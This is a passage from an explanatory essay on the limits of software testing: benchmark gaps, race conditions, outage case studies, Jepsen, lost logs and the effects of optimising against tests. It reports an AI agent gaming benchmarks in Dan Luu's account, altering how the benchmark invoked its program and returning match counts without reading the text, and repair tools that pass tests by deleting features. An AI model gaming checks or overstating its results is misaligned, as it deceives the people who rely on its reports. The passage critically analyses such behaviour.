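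FrankenSQLite has a program that compares its behaviour with the original's, but matching results don't show how the database computed them. According to a copy of FrankenSQLite's project description, the developer had written a storage engine with "extensive tests", but the database did not yet use it by default. Queries ran on a simpler engine that kept its tables in memory, so at that stage the tested engine would not have made users' default queries faster, however fast it was.

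FrankenSQLite's description presents the project as a fix for SQLite's limited throughput when many users write at once, so speed was part of its purpose, and SQLite was an obvious standard for comparison. One Hacker News reader objected that it was unfair to judge the AI by a "hidden requirement", since the developer might never have asked for speed. Another replied that good programmers do many things without being told. The objection would be stronger if the program had no predecessor.

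Human experts make related mistakes. In September 2016 someone reported quadratic behaviour in SQLite that should have been linear, in a ticket that refers back to a planner change from that March, SQLite's *Check-in [96ea990942]* (2016). Few programs have been tested as much as SQLite, whose developers say their test code is roughly 600 times as large as the database itself.

The test suite of PostgreSQL, a larger database, has the same limit. *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* (Vonng, 2026) examined pgrust, an AI-assisted translation that passed 46,066 queries from PostgreSQL's own regression suite, and found no sign that anyone had altered the expected answers. But the suite checks what the queries return, the public version of pgrust runs the test files one after another, and its developer says nobody has tuned it for speed. The developer also reports that an unreleased version is 50%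 faster than PostgreSQL on a standard transaction benchmark, but the passed queries are no evidence for or against that figure.

### Would a review have found it?

Readers of the March article suggested having an AI agent review the code, and its writer tested the idea in Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*. Five leading models wrote code for ten common situations in which software fails in production, then reviewed their own work, over 3,000 trials in all. They caught the critical failure 13% of the time when asked for an open-ended review, and every time when the question named the circumstances, such as a thousand clients calling at once.

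In one task, the model had to export a database table to a file. Its code loaded the whole table into memory first, which works for a small table. The review still praised the code for handling rows one at a time. When asked what would happen with 500 million rows, the model calculated that the rows would need about 500 GB of memory and the program would crash.

Another task was to retry a request when a service fails. The models made clients wait longer after each failure, but every client waited equally long, so they could return in waves and overload the service again. Google's Service Control had a similar fault in June 2025. Depending on the model, the review caught the fault in the models' code 4% to 63% of the time. The experiment covers only ten situations, which the writer chose because they cause trouble, so 13% is not a general rate for code review. The results do suggest that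 the models had the knowledge but were not asked the right question, much like a programmer who has never been told how big the table will get.

### The pattern that stopped Cloudflare

On 2 July 2019 Cloudflare released a new rule for its firewall, which inspects requests for signs of attack. Within minutes the processors handling its web traffic worldwide were almost fully occupied, and visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages. The outage lasted 27 minutes. John Graham-Cumming, then the company's chief technology officer, explained it in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*.

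The rule contained a regular expression, a pattern for finding text. Part of it amounted to `.*.*=.*`, where `.*` matches any stretch of characters, including none, and `=` matches an equals sign. If the text has no equals sign, a simple matching program tries every combination of lengths for the first two `.*` parts before it fails. From one starting point, a text of *n* characters allows (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 combinations, which is 66 for 10 characters and about 50 million for 10,000.

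The rule passed Cloudflare's automated tests, which checked that rules caught attacks and let legitimate requests through. Cloudflare then released it in a mode that records matches without blocking anyone. This protected customers from wrong matches, but the servers still had to run the pattern on their traffic. Graham-Cumming wrote that the test suite could not identify excessive processor use. A few weeks earlier, while trying to make the firewall use less processing power, engineers had mistakenly removed a safeguard against patterns that used too much of it. The release procedure also allowed a rule to go out to the whole world at once.

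Afterwards, Cloudflare planned to have its test suite measure the performance of every rule. It also planned to switch to a matching program, either RE2 or Rust's, that guarantees a running time proportional to the length of the text. This guarantee prevents this kind of failure even for patterns and texts that nobody tests.

### Counting work instead of seconds

Teams often don't test performance, although they could easily test for the worst cases. A test of `pay_interest` could count the records that the function reads with 1,000 accounts and again with 2,000. The counts would be 500,500 and 2,001,000, about four times as many reads for twice the data, while an efficient version would make roughly twice as many. Because the test counts reads instead of measuring time, noise does not affect it, and nobody has to agree on an acceptable number of seconds.

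Finding smaller slowdowns requires regression benchmarks, which compare each new version of a program with the last. A report by CodSpeed, a company that runs such benchmarks, titled *core*, compares a proposed change to Turso's database with the main version. Some of the benchmarks run on a simulated processor, which gives steadier readings than timing a real one. The suite skipped 105 of its 428 benchmarks and reported no overall change.

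Comparing a new version's speed with an earlier version's avoids the need for a fixed limit, but it works only if the earlier version was fast enough. If FrankenSQLite's developer had started regression benchmarks on the day of the March article, the 1,815 milliseconds would have become the baseline. A benchmark against the original SQLite would have exposed the problem immediately.

Companies with many servers can also look for slowdowns after release. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's system, which monitors about 800,000 series of measurements from hundreds of services on millions of servers and finds slowdowns as small as 0.005%. On a million servers, a slowdown of that size equals the work of 50 machines. A tester comparing whole runs would need 72 million runs of each version to detect a change that small, given the 10% variation assumed earlier.

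FBDetect gets around this by sampling which functions the servers are running and comparing the share of time each one takes. If a function uses 0.1% of a service's processing time and becomes 5% slower, the whole service slows by only 0.005%, but the 5% is much easier to see in that function's own figures. The system also has to discard false alarms, for example when programmers merely move work from one function to another. It detects slowdowns only after users have received the slower version, and a small company has too little traffic to do the same.

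A benchmark also has to check that the program does its job. The makers of the database SpacetimeDB published figures of over 100,000 money transfers a second. In *Let's talk benchmarks*, two months later, Cloutier (2026) apologised for those figures. The company had since found and fixed faults in the database that made them misleading. Cloutier maintains that the benchmark itself was sound.

### Agents that are asked to make code faster

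The first large benchmarks of AI agents on performance work date from 2025. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues) has 102 tasks from ten software projects. The agent received a performance test and had to make the code nearly as fast as a human expert had. The leading agents of the time succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks. They often failed because they looked for the slow part in the wrong place or made only superficial changes. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues) has 498 tasks, and agents achieved on average less than 0.15 times the expert's speed-up. *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues), with 140 tasks, also found a substantial gap between agents and experts.

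Models have become much stronger since, so these scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The tasks also start from a slowdown that someone has already noticed and measured. An agent that does well on them may still write a slow `find_account` when nobody mentions speed.

By 2026 an agent could produce an impressive benchmark result with hardly any supervision, but it was harder to know whether to believe the result. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, the programmer Dan Luu describes having OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol work in a loop for a month on a regular expression matcher. The agent had instructions not to overfit, meaning not to tune the program to the benchmarks it could run. On rebar, a fairly comprehensive benchmark suite, the program appeared to be 1.4 times as fast as Rust's matcher.

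Luu then tried the search tool ripgrep's benchmarks, which the agent had not been working on. The new program was ten times slower than Rust's on these, and some cases took so long that Luu stopped waiting. Next, Luu told the agent that it would be judged on held-out benchmarks. The program improved to 2.4 times slower than Rust's overall, or about four times slower on the benchmarks that seemed to matter. Luu found this more effective than telling an agent not to cheat, but has not tried enough examples to know whether it generally is.

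Even the original lead turned out to be false. The agent had changed how the rebar benchmarks called its program, which allowed shortcuts that the normal setup does not. With that corrected, the program was 1.5 times slower than Rust's. After a few more hours, the agent reported a lead again. Luu spent another minute checking and found that in one benchmark, the program returned the number of matches without looking at the text.

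People have long gamed benchmarks, and any measure can stop reflecting what it stands for when someone tries to raise it. When buyers compared workstations by a benchmark suite called SPEC, engineers at Sun found a way to make one of its programs run 12 times as fast. Luu says that gaming a benchmark used to take skilled engineers a lot of time and now takes a few minutes of typing. Luu reports seeing a misleading benchmark claim at least once a week.

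Luu wrote the account in about half an hour and warns that its numbers are more likely than usual to be wrong. It also covers only one project, which was deliberately left without strict checks. Some of the gains were real. The program beat Rust's on certain uses, and Luu thinks cheap specialised code like this could be worthwhile. But separating real gains from false ones required benchmarks the agent had not used, and those were hard to find. The first few Luu considered were already part of rebar.

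## Why do tests miss inconsistent data, and the loss of logs and alerts that would reveal it?

A tester needs only one caller and enough accounts to show that `pay_interest` is slow. Some of the worst faults in `transfer` appear only when two customers pay at the same moment or the server crashes halfway through, and ordinary tests don't create either situation. These faults can leave wrong balances without causing an error, so the bank relies on its logs and alerts to discover them. A rewrite can also remove the logs and alerts without failing a test.

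### Two payments at the same moment

A crash between the debit and the credit would lose Anna's 30 euros, but the bank's total can also change without one. Suppose `change_balance` reads the old balance and then writes the new one:

```
function change_balance(id, change):
    account = find_account(id)
    old = account.balance              # read
    account.balance = old + change     # write
```

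Anna has 100, Ben has 20 and Zoe has nothing, which makes 120 in all. Anna pays Ben 30 and Zoe 50 at the same moment, and the two debits overlap:

| Step | Payment to Ben | Payment to Zoe | Anna's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | writes 70 | | 70 |
| 4 | | writes 50 | 50 |

Anna's balance should be 20, but the second write has overwritten the first. Engineers call this a lost update. Both payments return "ok", but once Ben and Zoe receive their money, all three have 50 and the total is 150, so the bank has created 30 euros.

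Each of the two payments has to read before it writes, so their four steps can happen in six orders, four of which lose an update. A test that makes one payment after the other always runs one of the two safe orders.

The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of steps. If two threads (sequences of steps that a computer runs side by side) have *n* steps each, they can run in (2*n*)! / (*n*!)² orders, the number of ways to choose which *n* of the 2*n* positions belong to one thread. Two threads of ten steps each have 184,756 orders, and three have about 5.6 trillion. At a thousand orders a second, testing them all would take three minutes for two threads and 176 years for three. If the server can also crash at any point, two threads have 705,431 possible sequences, ranging from no steps to all twenty.

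These numbers overstate the difficulty, because most steps of two payments touch different data and their order doesn't matter. *Common Safety Pitfalls Found by Jepsen* cites Majumdar and Niksic, who showed that a small random subset of failure scenarios can also be enough to reach a chosen level of coverage.

But an ordinary test suite does not sample the possible orders of operations at all. Even a test that starts two payments together will rarely make them collide. Suppose a microsecond passes between the read and the write. If a tester starts two payments to the same account at random moments within one millisecond, they overlap about once in 500 tries. When the test fails, a second run will almost certainly pass, so the team may blame the test. In production, a shop that receives ten payments a second at random times would lose about nine of them a day.

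A database transaction is a group of steps that takes effect completely or not at all. A database can also isolate transactions, so that overlapping ones have the same result as if they had run one at a time. Putting all of `transfer` in an isolated transaction protects the bank from both the crash and the lost update.

Developers can easily leave a step out of the transaction, though. Suppose `transfer` checks Anna's balance first and puts only the debit and the credit in a transaction. Anna has 100 and sends 80 to Ben and 80 to Zoe at the same time. Both checks run before either debit, so both payments pass. The two transactions then run correctly, one after the other. The total amount of money stays the same, but Anna's balance is −60.

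### How an outdated check cut off DynamoDB

On 19 October 2025, an outdated check of this kind cut off DynamoDB, a database service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the company's Northern Virginia region. Many of Amazon's other services depend on it. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into numeric network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that keep its DNS records up to date. A Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that each name should lead to. Three Enactors, running independently of each other, put the plans into effect. The failure happened like this:

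1. One Enactor, here called A, took a plan and checked that it was newer than the one in force. It made this check only once, at the start.
2. A then ran into unusually long delays as it updated the names one by one.
3. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor, B, quickly applied one of them to every name.
4. B began to clean up by deleting plans much older than its own. At the same time, A reached DynamoDB's main name in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one.
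5. B's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in force. DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address.
6. With the active plan gone, no Enactor could apply another one, and engineers had to repair the records by hand.

This is a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order or at particular times. Each Enactor changed the records in transactions, but A's check came before the transactions, like the balance check that let Anna overspend. The article *AWS re:Invent 2025* summarises a later talk in which Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team described a race among three Enactors.

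The faulty record appeared at 11:48 pm. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes, and customers could connect to DynamoDB again by 2:40 am. But EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, did not fully recover until 1:50 pm. The program that manages its physical machines has to renew its hold on each one every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew so many at once that the renewals expired before it could finish, and it queued them all again. AWS had no established procedure for this situation and has since promised a new test suite that exercises this recovery.

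Someone who knew the order of events could write a simple test for the race. The test would pause A after its check, let B finish, let A continue, and then run the clean-up. But to write it before the outage, a tester would have had to think of that order.

### How Jepsen finds lost data

A program that relies on transactions is only as safe as its database. Since 2013 Jepsen has tested more than two dozen databases, message queues and similar systems for broken promises of this kind. It works as follows:

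1. Jepsen installs the real program on a group of machines. In Jepsen's *Dgraph 1.0.2*, for example, there were five.
2. Several clients send random operations at the same time.
3. Meanwhile Jepsen causes trouble, for example by cutting network connections, changing clocks or crashing some of the machines.
4. It records what each client asked for and what answer it got.
5. A checker compares this history with a model of what the database should do.

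The Dgraph tests began with what Jepsen calls a bank test. Some clients move money between accounts while others read all the balances, and the total must never change. `transfer` breaks this invariant.

Another method finds contradictions in the order of transactions. Jepsen's tests of the database MariaDB Galera Cluster changed rows only by adding a unique number to the end of a list. Any client that read the list could then tell which transactions had written to it, and in which order. A program called Elle uses these lists to work out which transactions must have come before others, then looks for cycles, in which a transaction would have to come before itself.

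The two payments from Anna's account, to Ben and to Zoe, form such a circle. Each payment read her balance before the other changed it, so each must have come before the other. No one-at-a-time order fits, which means the database did not isolate them. Elle can detect this without knowing what Anna's balance should be, so it also avoids part of the oracle problem.

Jepsen's *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2* (2026) reports that the database allowed lost updates even when nothing had failed. With the recommended settings, it also lost confirmed transactions when machines crashed in quick succession, because it confirmed them before writing them to disk. Kingsbury's *NATS 2.12.1* (2025) reports a similar problem in a messaging system that by default wrote its data to disk only every two minutes. A test that stores a message and reads it back would pass anyway, because the message is still in memory.

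Some recently reported faults appeared without unusual conditions. In *ParticleDB 1.1.4* (October 2026), Kingsbury reported 96 problems in a database that the company Orkes makes for AI applications. ParticleDB's home page advertised "Full ACID", the standard set of guarantees for transactions, and described the database as "formally proven", although no specification was available during the tests. Among other faults, deleted tables came back in distorted forms, text turned into numbers, and some rows could not be deleted.

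Most of the 96 problems required only one server and one client, with no failures. All but ten seemed to be gone in the last version Kingsbury tested. But that version still lost confirmed data in normal operation with the default settings, and it allowed lost updates even with the strictest settings. Orkes, which paid for the tests, says a later version fixes the rest.

Jepsen's tests vary from run to run, so a clean result may only mean that the bad order did not come up.

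### Most of the worst failures needed no rare timing

Timing that no tester could reproduce does not cause most production failures, despite what the count of orders suggests, according to a study of five distributed systems. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 198 severe failures that users had reported in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. It classified 48 as catastrophic because all or most users lost access or data, and 19 of those involved actual or potential data loss.

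The researchers traced 92% of the catastrophic failures to code that handled an error badly. In these cases, the program detected a minor error, but its error-handling code made the problem much worse.

| Cause | Share of the 48 catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The code ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% |
| The code shut the whole system down over a minor error | 8% |
| The programmer had left a note such as "TODO" in place of the handling | 2% |
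| The handling was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the fault | 23% |
| The handling was wrong in a more complicated way | 34% |
| Error handling was not the cause | 8% |

The first four rows add up to 58%, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the faults behind all of these failures. In HBase, for example, a program splitting a large table deleted the record of the old part and failed to create the new ones, which lost the data, and it wrote "split failed" to the log. The fix made the program try again. In MapReduce, a "TODO" in the error-handling code left jobs hanging after a rare restart, and a user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to stop them.

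The figures for all 198 failures point the same way:

- The failure always happened if the right events came in the right order in 74% of cases.
- Three machines were enough to reproduce it in 98%, although most of the failures had occurred on large clusters.
- A unit test, which runs a small part of the program by itself, could reproduce it in 77%.
- The failure depended on how threads overlapped in only 20 cases, or about 10%.

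Tests miss some failures because an ordinary test cannot reliably create the conditions for them, such as a collision within a microsecond. They miss others because nobody wrote the test, although someone could have. Most of the failures in these five systems were of the second kind, and most of ParticleDB's problems seem to have been too.

Tests tend to miss the code that handles failures because nothing goes wrong in an ordinary test. A team can therefore have thousands of tests and still never have run the line that shuts down the cluster.

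The 77% figure also relies on hindsight. The unit test that reproduces one HBase failure has to start a small cluster, begin recovering a server's data, bring that server back, send it new data, and only then assign the data to another server. The order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event. A programmer who has read the bug report can write such a test, but finding the order beforehand is much harder. The 58% figure is better evidence of neglect, because a tester could have exposed most of those failures by making the error happen once.

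Yuan and colleagues' sample probably also contains too few timing faults, because it consists of severe failures that users noticed and reported. A lost update that gives one customer an extra 30 euros would rarely be included. In Lou and colleagues' study of silent failures, 39% of the failures needed particular timing, while 26% of those in Yuan and colleagues' sample did not always happen. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined timing differently.

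### Logs that no test checks

Users in the silent-failure study mostly noticed something wrong through odd entries in logs or files, or slower tasks. Logs matter most when no error appears, and a program can lose them without any change to its results. Suppose the bank adds one line to `transfer` where it refuses a payment for lack of money:

```
    if payer.balance < amount:
        log("transfer refused", from, to, amount)
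        return "insufficient funds"
```

An alert notifies an engineer if "transfer refused" appears in the log more than a hundred times in a minute, which might mean that someone is trying out stolen accounts. A programmer or coding agent later rewrites `transfer` and leaves out the line that logs this message, or changes its wording to "payment declined". All four tests still pass, because they check only return values and balances. The alert now always counts zero, as it would if no transfers were being refused.

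A test that looked for the line in the log would have failed, so this gap is neglected, not structural.

A programmer described a similar loss in April 2026. An AI agent had added code to three services that was supposed to measure how long each call to another company's system took and save the result in a database. All 1,297 tests passed, but the third service's database had no column for the result, and the code that links the program's data to the database did not include it. The program calculated the time and attached it to an object in memory, but never saved it and raised no error.

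The tests missed this because none of them saved the new value and read it back from the database. They also built a fresh database from the program's own definitions each time, so they could not show whether an existing database had received the new column. The programmer found the problem only by opening the file, after finding the first two services complete.

This is one person's account, and there is little systematic evidence about how often such losses happen. None of the studies described here measured how many tests check logs, metrics or traces, or how often a rewrite removes them without anyone noticing.

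Some evidence suggests that programmers keep useful logs even without tests. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the program logged an explicit error message in 76% of the failures, and it logged every event that led to the failure in 84%. Programmers who ignored errors still logged them in all but one case. But the logs were noisy, with a median of 824 messages per failure even after the researchers had reduced each test to a minimum. An earlier study by the same group looked at programs that run on a single machine, and found an explicit error message in only 43% of the failures.

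### When the monitoring finds nothing wrong

Even if the logs and measurements are all there, they may not cover what users experience. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, describe incidents at Microsoft's Azure in which customers had serious problems while the monitoring showed a healthy system. They define a gray failure by comparing the two views:

| | Monitoring finds no problem | Monitoring finds a problem |
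|---|---|---|
| Users have no problem | Normal operation | Early warning, or a false alarm |
| Users have a problem | Gray failure | Ordinary failure, which the system or its staff can repair |

In one type of incident, a virtual machine lost most of its network connection, for example because of a faulty driver. Azure checked each machine through a heartbeat, a regular signal that the machine is still running. The heartbeat went to the monitoring program through the physical computer that hosted the machine, not through the broken connection, so the machine looked healthy until a customer complained.

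A heartbeat test, like a test of `transfer` that checks only the return value, gives a correct result but checks less than people need.

Gray failure can also make redundancy harmful. Azure's data centres have several central switches, and if one stops, traffic takes another route. But a switch that silently drops some of its traffic stays in use. Suppose a request needs responses from *m* servers, and each response passes through one of *n* switches at random. If one switch is faulty, the chance that the request uses it at least once is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ᵐ. With 20 switches and 100 servers this is 99.4%, so one faulty switch can slow down almost every request. Adding switches makes it more likely that at least one is faulty.

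Huang and colleagues write that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents. They base this on their experience at Azure and give no count.

The AWS outage included several of the cases in the table. Customers of Network Load Balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, had connection errors from 5:30 am, but AWS's monitoring did not detect the problem until 6:52. The errors began with false alarms. New servers went into service before their network settings had arrived, so health checks failed on healthy machines and the system removed them. Engineers eventually turned off the automatic removal.

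Customers also could not open support cases. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass a program that supplies account data if that program failed. The program returned invalid answers instead of failing, so the Support Center did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers.

A system's own status display can be wrong as well. *Orkes Conductor 5.3.2* (Kingsbury, 2026) reports tests of a program that runs tasks in a set order for other software. The program sometimes marked a job as completed although its tasks had never run, so an alert for failed jobs would not have gone off. Orkes has since released fixes for this and the other serious safety problems.

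### How AI agents write logs and traces

In January 2026 the software company Quesma published *Benchmarking OpenTelemetry*, which tested whether AI models can add traces to a program, one for each user action. Each of 14 models attempted 23 tasks three times, across 11 programming languages. Most of the tasks involved small services of about 300 lines. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 29% of its attempts, and GPT-5.2 in 26%.

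Many solutions compiled but produced faulty traces. In one task, a user searched and received results, and then someone made a separate request with an invalid code. These actions should have produced two traces, but some models joined them into one. An engineer who looked up the failed request would have found it mixed with a successful search. Quesma suggests that the models added tracing to each web request mechanically, regardless of which requests belonged together.

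Quesma's tests check the names of the steps, how they connect and whether each action has its own identifier, so traces are quite testable if someone chooses to test them. The benchmark did not measure how many of the faulty solutions would have passed the services' ordinary tests. Some failures had other causes, such as trouble building Java programs. The scores are also out of date, because the ranking in Quesma's *Can AI instrument OpenTelemetry?* includes no model newer than early 2026, and the leading models have improved greatly since then.

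Evidence from real projects is less dramatic. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from AI agents with 3,276 from people in 81 open-source projects. In 45 of the 77 projects where anyone changed the logging, people did so in a larger share of their pull requests than agents. In a typical project, agents changed the logging about 16% less often.

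When agents did add logs, they tended to add more per line of code than people did, mainly because their changes were smaller. In pull requests of more than 2,500 lines, people and agents added logs at almost the same rate. Their log messages were also similar in length. The study counted log statements but did not judge whether they would help anyone find a fault.

Requests for logging had little effect. The researchers could see instructions for 1,308 agent pull requests, and only 61 of these had an instruction about logging. Agents followed 5 of the 15 logging instructions in task descriptions, which is the source of the study's 67% non-compliance figure. They followed 3 of the 36 instructions in project files to add logging, but some agents may never have received those files. Agents changed logging in 14.8% of the pull requests with a logging instruction and 20.8% of those without one.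 The difference was not statistically significant, and 61 pull requests are too few to detect a modest effect.

Ouatiti and colleagues write that poor logging rarely breaks the build, the automated step that compiles and tests a program. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. They found that people made 72.5% of the later repairs to the agents' logging, mostly by fixing the code without commenting on it in review. Without such comments, an agent cannot learn from review that its logging was inadequate.

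## What should we expect when someone or something is judged only by tests?

The engineers behind the Cloudflare, AWS and CrowdStrike outages were not trying to fool their tests. They wrote code for a purpose, and the tests happened to miss a fault in it. Tests become less reliable when they are the only judge and an optimiser is at work, meaning any person, team or program that changes its work to raise a score. The test result is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the good software that people want. Three effects can separate the two:

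- **Selection:** the tests let wrong programs through along with right ones, so an optimiser that tries many programs may keep a wrong one.
- **Diverted effort:** the optimiser spends its limited time on what the tests check and neglects the rest.
- **Gaming:** the optimiser works on the test instead of the task.

### Selection: most programs that pass may be wrong

Suppose a tool generates 1,000 programs at random. Of these, 20 are correct, 80 are wrong but pass the tests, and 900 fail. The tool accepts the 100 that pass, but only a fifth of them are correct. In general, if a share *c* of the candidates is correct and a share *w* is wrong but passes, the correct share of the accepted programs is *c* / (*c* + *w*).

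A tool that stops at the first program to pass the tests will find one within 10 tries about 65% of the time, and within 50 tries more than 99% of the time. However long the search takes, the program it finds has a one in five chance of being correct.

Researchers ran into this problem in automatic program repair long before coding agents existed. The repair tool GenProg changed code at random and kept the versions that passed more tests. Qi and colleagues also counted its individual repairs and found that, of the 414 reported, 110 were plausible and 5 of those were correct.

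Of the 110 plausible repairs, 104 only deleted part of the program's behaviour. Often the only test that used a feature failed because of the bug, so removing the feature made the test pass. One bug was a faulty safety check in libtiff, a library for reading images. GenProg's repairs removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code.

To see how much GenProg's search contributed, the researchers built Kali, a tool that can only remove behaviour. Kali found plausible repairs for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. They also gave GenProg stronger tests that exposed its wrong repairs. After two rounds of this, GenProg no longer produced wrong repairs, but it didn't find any correct ones to replace them.

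Long and Rinard's *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (2016) measured how rare correct repairs are, using two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real bugs in eight open-source programs. The tools' candidates included no correct repair for 45 of the bugs, and no more than four for any bug. Wrong repairs that passed the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes a thousand to one. For PHP, which had about ten times as many tests as any of the others, the ratio was only tens to one.

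Giving the tools more kinds of repair to try meant that they could in principle fix more bugs, but they often fixed fewer correctly. They ran out of time, or they first found a wrong repair that passed the tests.

Prophet still did well on bugs it could repair. Its standard set of candidates contained a correct repair for 19 bugs, and for 15 of these the first candidate to pass the tests was correct. Prophet had learned what successful human repairs look like and tried similar ones first, so its success depended on information that was not in the tests.

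Where the code comes from can matter as much as the tests. In the example of 1,000 programs, 80 of the 980 wrong ones, or about 8%, passed the tests. Suppose a careful programmer writes 1,000 programs, gets 90% of them right, and runs the same tests on them. All 900 correct programs pass, and so do about 8 of the 100 wrong ones, so more than 99% of the passing programs are correct. This estimate is somewhat too favourable, because a careful programmer's mistakes are probably subtler than random ones and harder for tests to catch. But it helps explain why a test suite that works well for a good team can fail badly as the only guide for an automatic search.

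### Students and repair tools with the same tests

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues compared repair tools with people. They collected 998 faulty programs that beginners submitted for six small assignments in a programming course. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to run every branch of a model solution. The repair tools worked with the instructor's suite, and the researchers used the other as held-out tests, which the author of the code cannot see or run.

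The median repair passed all the tests available to the tool and 75% of the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break something than to fix it.

One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's program failed only one of the six tests in the generated suite, the one with the numbers 2, 0 and 1. Using that suite, GenProg changed the program to return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. The program then passed all six tests, because only the test it had failed had a second number smaller than the first, and that test's right answer happened to be the third number. But for 6, 2 and 8 the program now returned 8, where the student's version had correctly returned 6.

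The students also worked towards a score, because their grade was proportional to the number of the instructor's tests their program passed. After each submission they learned that number but did not see the tests. Their finished programs also failed held-out tests, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the students and the tools. The result shows that people can overfit to tests they have never seen, but it is weak evidence about professionals, because these students were beginners writing programs of about 20 lines.

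### Diverted effort: ten hours to spend

Selection doesn't require the optimiser to respond to the tests, but most people do respond to how others judge them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents expected this to lead teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

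In their model:

1. A worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost that depends on all of these efforts.
2. The employer benefits from the efforts but may not be able to observe the benefit directly.
3. The employer sees only signals, which are imperfect measures of some of the efforts.
4. The wage is a fixed sum plus a rate for each signal.
5. The worker chooses the efforts that give the best pay after subtracting the personal cost.

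If an hour of work is equally tiring whatever the task, the worker spends it on the task that pays most. A task that nobody can measure earns nothing extra, so any reward for a measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one.

Suppose a programmer has ten hours and divides them between tested work, *t*, and untested work, *u*. The software's true value is 2√*t* + 2√*u*, so each further hour on the same kind of work adds less than the last.

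| Division of the ten hours | Tested part, 2√*t* | Untested part, 2√*u* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 5, *u* = 5 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| *t* = 10, *u* = 0 | 6.32 | 0 | 6.32 |

The best use of the ten hours is to split them evenly between the tested and untested parts. A programmer whose manager looks only at the tested part will spend all ten hours on it. Compared with the even split, this raises the score the manager sees by 41% and lowers the true value by 29%.

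Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that it can be best not to reward measured results at all. In their model of a home renovation, the owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't check attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The builder takes some satisfaction in the work and will put in a certain number of hours without a bonus, divided as the owner asks. A bonus for speed would draw all of those hours to speed, so the best contract of the kind they studied pays a fixed wage. They note that contracts for home renovation rarely reward timely completion, while contracts for commercial buildings, whose quality is easier to specify, often do.

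### When more optimisation makes things worse

In the ten-hour example, the worst outcome is that the untested work is not done. But software can be worse than useless if, for example, it lets strangers empty customers' accounts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied how bad the result can get when a machine keeps improving an incomplete measure. Their model makes these assumptions:

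- The world has *L* attributes that a person cares about, and more of each is better.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- The machine's goal, the proxy, depends on only some of the attributes. More of each of these raises its score.
- The machine changes the world gradually and eventually gets as high a score as possible.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could reduce a missing attribute further, use the freed resources for one the proxy includes, and raise its score.

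Their main theorem says when this is disastrous: any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or bad for the person, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. Under these conditions, the person's well-being ends up below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes, as long as it leaves some out. The first condition holds, for example, when each attribute matters less and less as it grows and some technical requirements are met.

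Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but the measure includes only the first two. As the system improves its score, the total benefit rises, levels off and then falls. In their simulation, the same happened whichever two attributes the measure included.

The theorem describes what happens in the limit, but no real team optimises forever, and the theorem doesn't predict how soon the harm begins. It also assumes that every gain uses up resources, which excludes attributes that improve together without using extra resources.

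### Gaming: working on the test

In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving students the answers to statewide tests of basic skills. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, the teacher wanted a better performance rating. Drilling arithmetic all day would at least have taught arithmetic, but these students had not learned even the skills that the tests measured.

A programmer can do the same with `transfer`. This version passes all four of its original tests:

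```
function transfer(from, to, amount):
    if to == "zoe":    return "unknown account"
    if amount == 0:    return "invalid amount"
    if amount == 500:  return "insufficient funds"
    set_balance("anna", 70)
    set_balance("ben", 50)
    return "ok"
```

The function sets Anna's balance to 70 and Ben's to 50, whoever pays whom. Passing the four tests is good evidence that a program works if the programmer was trying to move money, because it is hard to get those cases right without handling most others. It is almost no evidence if the programmer was only trying to pass the tests.

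An optimiser benefits from gaming tests when it knows or can change them, and when gaming them is easier than doing the task. It does not have to intend to cheat. GenProg kept random changes that scored well, and some of those had broken the scoring. Many of the repairs it reported for PHP were wrong for this reason. The script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP and ran on the copy of PHP that GenProg had just changed, so a change that made this copy crash could count as a pass. Only 29 of the 196 reported PHP repairs were plausible.

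### Goodhart's law

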